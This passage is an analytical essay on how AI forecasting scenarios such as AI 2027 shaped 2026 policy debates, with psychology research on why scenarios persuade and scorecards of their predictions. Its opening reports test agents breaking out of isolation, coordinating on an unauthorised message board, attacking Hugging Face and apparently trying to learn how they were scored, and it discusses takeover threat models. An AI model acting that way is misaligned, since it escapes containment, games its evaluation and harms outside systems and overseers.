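That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

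Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this break-in as one of two reasons for his new position. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The break-in did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This short scenario is a warning about what such agents would be able to do, so it could still be correct if no such attack happened in 2027.

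Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

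Other company leaders quickly supported the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

### How Washington responded

Congress became alarmed a few days before Amodei's essay. Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on 8 September that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

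The Republican leaders of both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and many Democrats spoke of the matter as work for 2027. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Coxon's warning clearly drew attention and put the issue on many members' agendas, but the reaction also shows that a vivid prediction can put off some of the officials it is meant to persuade.

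The White House chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Amodei called the accord only "a start". Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

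Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order makes a favourite term of the scenario writers official, but it also makes the term meaningless, since an ordinary chatbot on a government website would now count as super intelligence. It is therefore poor evidence that the president had accepted the scenario writers' ideas.

Kokotajlo testified the next day to a subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent. He recommended giving investigators far better access, since METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents and had spent only six days at OpenAI. He also recommended that companies put less of their computing power into AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI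 and Anthropic each used about half of theirs that way, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share.

### China and the Manchester Compact

In September the administration agreed to the dialogue with China and the incident channel, which Amodei later praised. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel would let each government tell the other about an accident, but it would not allow the data-centre inspections that Plan A requires. Within days, however, the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described a refusal to go further "despite Xi summit progress".

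After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. The employees' letter, Amodei's essay and *AI 2040* had all called for international cooperation, and so had many governments. Nothing public shows which of them, if any, Trump had in mind.

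On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. He was describing something close to the scenario writers' intelligence explosion, but by then AI companies were also describing the same process in public. No other country is yet bound by the compact.

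### Stories and incidents as rival causes

The strongest case that one of these texts affected an American decision is that Amodei's first essay influenced the September accord. The essay came out 17 days before the accord, and both call for outside evaluators. Amodei also signed the accord, so his ideas had an obvious route to the White House. But METR had already investigated OpenAI from outside in August, and the government had been working on oversight for months. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the president signed the June order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. The June order preceded the July letter, whose signatories said they were building on work already under way.

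Real incidents are the best rival explanation. Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and several companies besides OpenAI had reported agents getting into outside systems. In his five-minute statement, Kokotajlo himself cited the Hugging Face break-in several times and never mentioned AI 2027. In November California sued OpenAI over the attack. These incidents gave officials good reason to want outside evaluators, even if they had read no scenarios.

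The order of events complicates this explanation. The break-in happened in July and METR reported in August, but Solender dates the frenzy in Congress to Coxon's post in September. An insider's warning seems to have caused alarm that the incident alone had not. The post had no plot, so its force came from Coxon's former job and the colleagues who agreed with him.

An official could have seen the break-in as a security failure at one company or as an early sign of people losing control of AI. California took roughly the first view, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, while Amodei and Kokotajlo took the second. Stories such as AI 2027 had made the second view familiar and may have helped some officials to see the break-in that way. But researchers had discussed an intelligence explosion since the 1960s, and no public document traces an official's view of the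 break-in to a particular story.

AI 2027's most likely effect on government is through its lead author, Kokotajlo. The story made him widely known, which probably helped him get invited to testify and present his proposals to senators. No released record shows that Vance or anyone else in government decided anything differently because of the story.

### Speculation, self-interest and capture

Critics of AI 2027 argued that nobody can predict when a line of research will pay off, so its dates and speeds were guesses presented as calculations. They particularly doubted its assumption that AI coding assistants would soon greatly speed up a laboratory's research. Kokotajlo and colleagues had called their task impossible but worth attempting, since it brought out connections they would otherwise have missed. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Part of the criticism has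 since lost force because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, but a correct guess about coding does not show that the later steps, such as an AI takeover, are likely.

The objection about self-interest applies more to the companies. Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he did not want the industry to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to go public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A general slowdown could protect its lead. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading companies.

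Amodei anticipated this criticism, saying that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. In November he added that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A company's account of its own motives deserves caution, but a rule's effect depends more on its design than on its supporters' motives. Paying for evaluators is harder for a small company than for Anthropic, whereas a limit on how quickly companies may use their newest models for research would restrain whichever company was ahead.

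In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

Kokotajlo had told senators that they could tell real restraint from public relations by whether the trend lines of progress towards automated AI research bent downwards. His colleague Lifland applied much the same standard in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). By his group's model, the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. A six-week delay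 to one of Anthropic's training runs would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but wanted them to be longer. He thought making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow, so he favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with Beijing. His estimates are uncertain and come from a group that wants stronger limits. They are still more useful than arguments about motive for judging the companies' promises, because other researchers can examine the model and compare its forecasts with what happens.

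## Experiments and surveys: why scenarios persuade

To test whether a story persuades people, experimenters give it to one randomly chosen group and a plainer text, or nothing, to another. If the groups then answer questions differently, the story is the likely cause. Nobody can find out what JD Vance would have thought about AI if he had never read AI 2027, and these experiments cannot explain a particular decision in Washington. But they help to explain why people believe some stories about the future.

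### The forecasters in Istanbul

*Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reported an experiment from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The US Navy's research office supported the research. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their jobs.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. Poland had been under martial law for seven months, so an invasion was easy to picture. Both groups thought their event unlikely, but the average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

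The longer story thus seemed more than three times as likely. It cannot be more likely, because every future with both an invasion and a break is also a future with a break. Judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break would be if the Soviets invaded. Their answer is high, which raises their estimate for the two events together.

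The forecasters can be partly defended, because each saw only one version and so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a route to a break that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate of 0.14 per cent was too low. The experiment cannot settle this, because nobody knows the true probability. This matters for policy because a vivid story might correct an official's underestimate or create an overestimate, and the official would feel equally convinced either way.

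Small changes to a question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the mistake, and only 11 per cent did so among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader can use this method on a scenario by imagining 100 futures, counting those in which the first step happens, and then counting how many of those also include the second.

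### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten happening is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely, and may not notice that the scenario as a whole will probably turn out wrong.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, applied the Istanbul result to futurists in *Burdensome Details*, suggesting that they might be spinning "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". His point applies equally to stories about AI disasters and to optimistic ones.

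But 11 per cent is the chance that the whole plot happens, and the ending may be more likely. If a story about a war has an 11 per cent chance of coming true as told, and five other routes to the same war each have a 4 per cent chance, the chance of war is 31 per cent (assuming that no two routes can both happen). Critics therefore also make a mistake when they dismiss the danger after multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps.

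A good plot can also draw attention away from dangers that have many small causes. Tversky and Kahneman noted that scenarios favour outcomes reached by a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If a plan has 20 independent weak points, each with a 3 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. No single weak point makes a compelling story, which may be one reason RAND's analysts so often began their imagined nuclear wars with a surprise attack.

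### Imagining an event and splitting it up

Simply picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the chances of the candidate they had imagined winning higher than the other group did, as he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978).

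But the outcome has to be easy to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness. Some students imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and thought they were more likely to catch it. Others tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, and thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. A scenario writer who cannot make a danger concrete may therefore do worse than one who gives a plain warning. A bomb exploding over a city is much easier to picture than software agents slowly escaping control.

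Splitting a possibility into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, has a similar effect. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate the chance that a death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73 per cent. The true figure was above 90 per cent, so in this case unpacking made the estimates more accurate.

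Philip Tetlock found that scenarios also swayed specialists in politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They came to rate many of the futures as more likely, including mutually exclusive ones, until their probabilities added up to more than one. The experts he considered most open-minded were the most affected, apparently because they could find something believable in every story. The exercises did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate overall.

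Tetlock's result complicates the usual advice to read several scenarios instead of one. Suppose an official reads three scenarios, at most one of which can come true, and gives them probabilities of 60, 50 and 40 per cent, which add up to 150 per cent. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 40, 33 and 27 per cent. These add up to 100 but leave no probability for a future that none of the scenarios describes.

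### Readers who lose themselves in a story

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story to the point that readers stop noticing their surroundings and feel they are in its world. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) designed a questionnaire to measure it. The students they tested read an account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were more likely to agree with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom.

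Green and Brock also asked readers to circle any passage that rang false, and the more absorbed readers circled fewer. This fits the theory that people absorbed in a story argue less with its claims. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. If the same is true of officials, a note that a scenario is not a prediction will do little to weaken its effect.

The evidence on cause is less firm, because Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed their readers were instead of controlling it. People who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. Experiments that compare readers of a story with people who did not read it avoid this problem, and their effects are usually small. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled many such experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading a story and holding the beliefs it promoted.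 Reading the story accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in those beliefs (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

### Killer robots, rebels and AI headlines

In 2016, Charli Carpenter complained that scholars rarely test the link between fiction and policy. She and Kevin Young later tested part of it in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which surveyed Americans about weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons, and reminding them of the films before the questions strengthened this link. The reminder had no clear effect on respondents as a whole. The link with film-watching is hard to interpret, because people who already dislike armed robots may enjoy films with robot villains.

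In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris (2018) randomly assigned participants to groups. Some participants read and watched extracts from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young people rebel against cruel governments. These participants were about 8 percentage points more likely than a control group to say that radical acts such as violent protest could be justified. Violent action scenes without an oppressive government did not have the same effect. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in the real government, although many commentators had assumed they did. The participants seem to have learned a lesson about when rebellion is right without deciding that they lived under a tyranny.

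A famous story can fail to change opinions even when it upsets its audience. On one evening in November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched "The Day After", the drama about nuclear war that depressed Reagan. Studies of viewers found that it made them think more about nuclear war but changed few of their views on arms policy.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested warnings about AI on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present problems, such as bias, or about benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction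 distracts people from other problems with AI. But a headline takes a few seconds to read and has no plot, so a long scenario might have a different effect.

### Do officials react like students?

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. National security officials know more about their subject, have to defend their views to colleagues, and can compare a story with secret information. But some experiments have used experienced people. The Istanbul participants were mostly professionals, and so were Tetlock's.

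Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists usually assume. Few of the experiments involved long stories, but the results put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks officials are immune to them.

Surveys can at least show what officials believe. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues invited 350 American specialists to complete a questionnaire, and 111 did so between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

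| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33 per cent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 per cent of respondents said 10 per cent or more, and most gave a lower figure |
| How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1 per cent |
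| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35 per cent said less than 1 per cent, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to say |

The first two answers are compatible only if many respondents think people could lose control of an AI without a disaster on that scale. Some may have been thinking of a single agent that escapes for a few days. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, six days after the survey closed, so news of it cannot explain the high figures. The survey also cannot show that scenarios produced those figures, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described opinions but did not test where they came from.

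The sample also limits what the figures show, because they depend on who was invited and who replied. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, and they acknowledge that people interested in AI risk are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Of those who answered, 87 per cent, or at most 97 people, put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 per cent or higher. On the extreme assumption that everyone who did not reply would have given a lower figure, the share among all 350 people invited would have been 28 per cent.

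Retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner wrote in the foreword that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Only 56 people gave figures for both the risk and their acceptable limit. Of these, 45 per cent put the risk above their limit and 16 per cent put it in the same range, so the majority is about 34 people and depends on including the second group.

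Seventeen respondents also gave dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of advanced AI arriving that were in an impossible order. They may have misunderstood the question, but their answers are a reason not to assume that a career in government protects people from mistakes like the one in Istanbul.

Security officials may agree about AI's biological risks partly because they lack laboratory experience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes an event at which a panellist noted that 70 per cent of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. This surprised the panellist, who had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked in a wet lab. The difference may arise because security specialists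 know more about what attackers want, or because they have heard the same few stories.

### Borrowed experience

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, whose prediction about *Ghost Fleet* its writers liked to quote, argue that fiction should affect elites as well as the public because people store impressions from novels and films much as they store memories of real events, and later draw on them in the same way. They call these impressions synthetic experiences. No serving official has fought a war between nuclear powers, so officials have little real experience of one to weigh against what they have read or watched.

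Their theory is plausible, but the historical examples are weaker than they first appear. The Diplomat reports that Reagan read Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, a novel about a conventional war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, before he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as an excellent picture of Soviet intentions, according to a memo by one of her advisers. That is strong evidence that he paid attention to the novel, but the article's claim that it led to higher spending on the navy and other conventional forces is very doubtful. Reagan's naval build-up began in 1981, five years before the book came out.

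Fiction has a clearer effect on how officials talk. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, quotes Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators". General Paul Selva spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of knowing what a lethal machine was thinking. Reynolds worries that such talk makes faster development look like the way to be safe and distracts from ordinary military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting targets. But both officials raised real questions about machines that kill, and they may have mentioned the film only because everyone knew it.

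### Credentials, secrecy and exact dates

Readers also judge a story by who tells it. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four subjects, including whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students believed the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others believed it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four subjects, trusted sources moved a net 23 per cent of opinions towards the article, and distrusted sources moved 7 per cent. A month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claims better than where they came from.

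Scenario writers who have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic benefit from similar trust. Part of that trust is reasonable, since they have seen systems that outsiders have not, but it should not extend to their guesses about foreign governments.

Secrecy also makes a claim more credible. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd (2014), found that people thought foreign policy information was of higher quality when they believed it was secret. This is a sensible rule of thumb, because governments do keep some of their best information secret, but it also favours claims that outsiders cannot check. The Air Force's missile estimates benefited from this in the late 1950s, as do former employees today when they hint at what a laboratory has built.

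Exact dates make a scenario easier to remember and repeat, but readers easily forget the uncertainty around them. In comments on a post by the AI Futures Project, one reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone there was "a year left" or perhaps two. When Kokotajlo pointed out that his median forecast had been later than 2027, the reader answered that many people associated the group with high confidence in that year, "for better or worse". A handful of comments cannot show how common this mistake is.

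Numbers can make officials more cautious. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals risk estimates either in words or as percentages. Those who received percentages were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence. Scenario writers would probably do better to give a probability with each date, since a date alone looks like a certainty.

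Finally, a story is more persuasive if it supports what an agency already wants to do. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An agency with that policy can easily use a story about losing a race to China, whereas a story about losing control of AI is a reason to slow down. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) describes an official rejecting a warning of this kind days after the researcher gave it in September. The official may have had good reasons, but the rejection was predictable given the Pentagon's policy.

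### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) combines several of these social explanations. "Deep hype" is a long-lasting pattern of promises to transform civilisation that are too vague and too distant for anyone to check yet. Ordinary product hype collapses when the product disappoints, but deep hype can keep attracting money and attention for many years.

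In this account, engineers and investors convey the promises through "sociotechnical fictions", which are imagined technologies presented in scenarios, prototypes and technical documents. Because these fictions come with the authority of science, audiences do not treat them as fiction. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital depends on them, since investors have to back companies whose products do not exist yet, and that this makes private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future.

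The account explains well why officials may take an invented future more seriously from an AI researcher than from a novelist. It fits AI 2027 less well, because that scenario makes dated, measurable claims that people can check within a few years. The political part of the account is too broad, because it connects AGI with a movement against regulation, while Kokotajlo and many others who expect AGI have asked governments for more oversight. The paper is also a work of theory based on statements by prominent people in the industry, so it can suggest how belief spreads but does not measure whether anyone was persuaded.

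### Using stories to test a policy

Defenders of scenarios can accept most of this research and still want officials to write scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes the most developed case of this kind for AI. It argues that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is following their own incentives. If the writer can't do it, the policy probably has a serious flaw. On the proposal that the United States should beat China to AGI, for example, the essayist Gwern asks what Washington would then do with a year's lead. It might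 sabotage China's programme, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Trying to write the scenario reveals that the proposal lacks a plan for what to do after winning the race.

The group found a gap in its own plan this way. While drafting the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the members wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. They realised that most of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they wanted governments to do first.

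A proposal that fails the test can still be useful. The group gives the example of legal liability for AI companies. In a story like AI 2027, the threat of lawsuits would do little once a company had to choose between running a dangerous system and falling behind China. But liability might still prevent smaller harms before then, or matter a great deal in a future without a race. The AI Futures Project accepts this and thinks the test works best for proposals that claim to solve the whole problem.

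It also acknowledges several drawbacks. A story has to follow one path, and writing that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" would be awkward. Writers may become more confident merely because they have filled in details, and may come to think their own story is more likely than the ones they never wrote. Carroll's experiment on the 1976 election suggests this last worry is justified.

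One reader also objected that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who has the authority to act. If a president halts a company's research in the story, the writer has assumed that the president legally can and that the company will obey. A policy might pass the test only because the writer gave the right people the right powers. Having a critic play the company or the foreign government, as in a war game, would expose some of these assumptions.

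Other planners prefer several futures to one detailed story. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither experts nor forecasting methods can predict AI reliably, so strategists should compare their options across a range of futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers five, from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The Centre chose them for variety as well as plausibility. A policy that works in all five is a safer choice than one that works only in its author's favourite, even if nobody can say how likely each one is.

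As with war games, a single plausible story is enough to show that a treaty has a loophole. A story in which the treaty works is much weaker evidence that it would work, because the writer controlled everything that happened. An agency could guard against the conjunction fallacy by having one team write the scenarios and a second team, which has not read them, estimate how likely the events are.

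## Scorecards: how the AI scenarios compare with events

AI 2027 and "Situational Awareness" contain enough dates and figures for anyone to check them, which is unusual for scenario narratives. Several people have graded them, including AI 2027's own writers. Most of the grades concern technology and money. The predictions about governments matter more for national security, and so far they have been less accurate.

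### How to grade a scenario

A grader first splits the scenario into claims that events could contradict. "The best score on this test reaches 85 per cent by the middle of 2025" is specific enough to grade, unlike "AI agents become more useful". The grader then decides what would count as success, ideally before looking at the results, and sets aside claims whose date has not arrived.

Counting hits is the simplest way to add up the results, and it suits events such as a government taking over a company. But a count treats a prediction that came true a month late like one that never came true, and gives easy predictions as much weight as hard ones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, admit that one passage they marked as correct was already true when they published the scenario.

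The alternative is to measure pace by dividing the change that happened by the change the scenario predicted for the same period. A score of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted. AI 2027's prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, is an example.

1. The best score at the start was 72 per cent.
2. The scenario had it rising to 85 per cent by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points.
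3. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points.
4. The pace was 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19.

The scenario was much more accurate on other measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

Seven of the 15 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded were about computing power. To stop that subject from dominating, they averaged the scores within each category before combining the categories, which gave an overall pace of 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Their reason for using categories was sensible, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on the choice of average.

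### AI 2027's grades in 2026

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027, and judged that most of its unquantified predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would start after 32 months and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

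The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole plot. The group estimated that this speedup was progressing at only about 17 per cent of the predicted pace, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In a randomised trial, open-source developers took longer to do their work when they could use the AI tools of that time.

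An independent tracker used the counting method. By April it had sorted 53 predictions from AI 2027 as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline figure was that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 per cent, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61 per cent without the untestable predictions, and to 87 per cent if the "emerging" ones are also left out. It falls to 32 per cent if only those confirmed or ahead are counted. The tracker's maker, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, has no connection with the scenario's writers but started the project because friends were dismissing AI 2027 too easily.

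In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with about 75 per cent as their main figure. Part of the rise may be due to a change in which of their predictions they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very low SWE-bench score, but also the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is hard to guess. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The survey they used to measure this showed no movement, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong one.

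The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that takes donations and recommends policy, so it has an interest in its best-known work looking accurate. But it published the individual scores, and the February grade made its warnings seem less urgent.

### The November update

On 5 November METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

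Five days later, the AI 2027 team published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The update calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80 per cent of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). It also put events five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

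The 1.7 figure covers all progress, including progress from buying more computers. In AI 2027, AI makes software research alone 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If computing power and better software contribute equally, as Aschenbrenner estimated, and AI speeds up only the software, software research must be running 2.4 times as fast to give 1.7 overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). So the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario in February was now ahead of it.

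All the update's writers now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They reached these dates by several routes:

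- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027.
- Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Employees' reports of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the new estimate, gave February 2027.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of these methods rely on evidence from the same company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Using 1.4 in the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3 times. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic removed most of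 the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, took it seriously. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company had said only that it might soon do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he worried that some people were overreacting and asked why they had needed this report to believe what the companies had been reporting for months.

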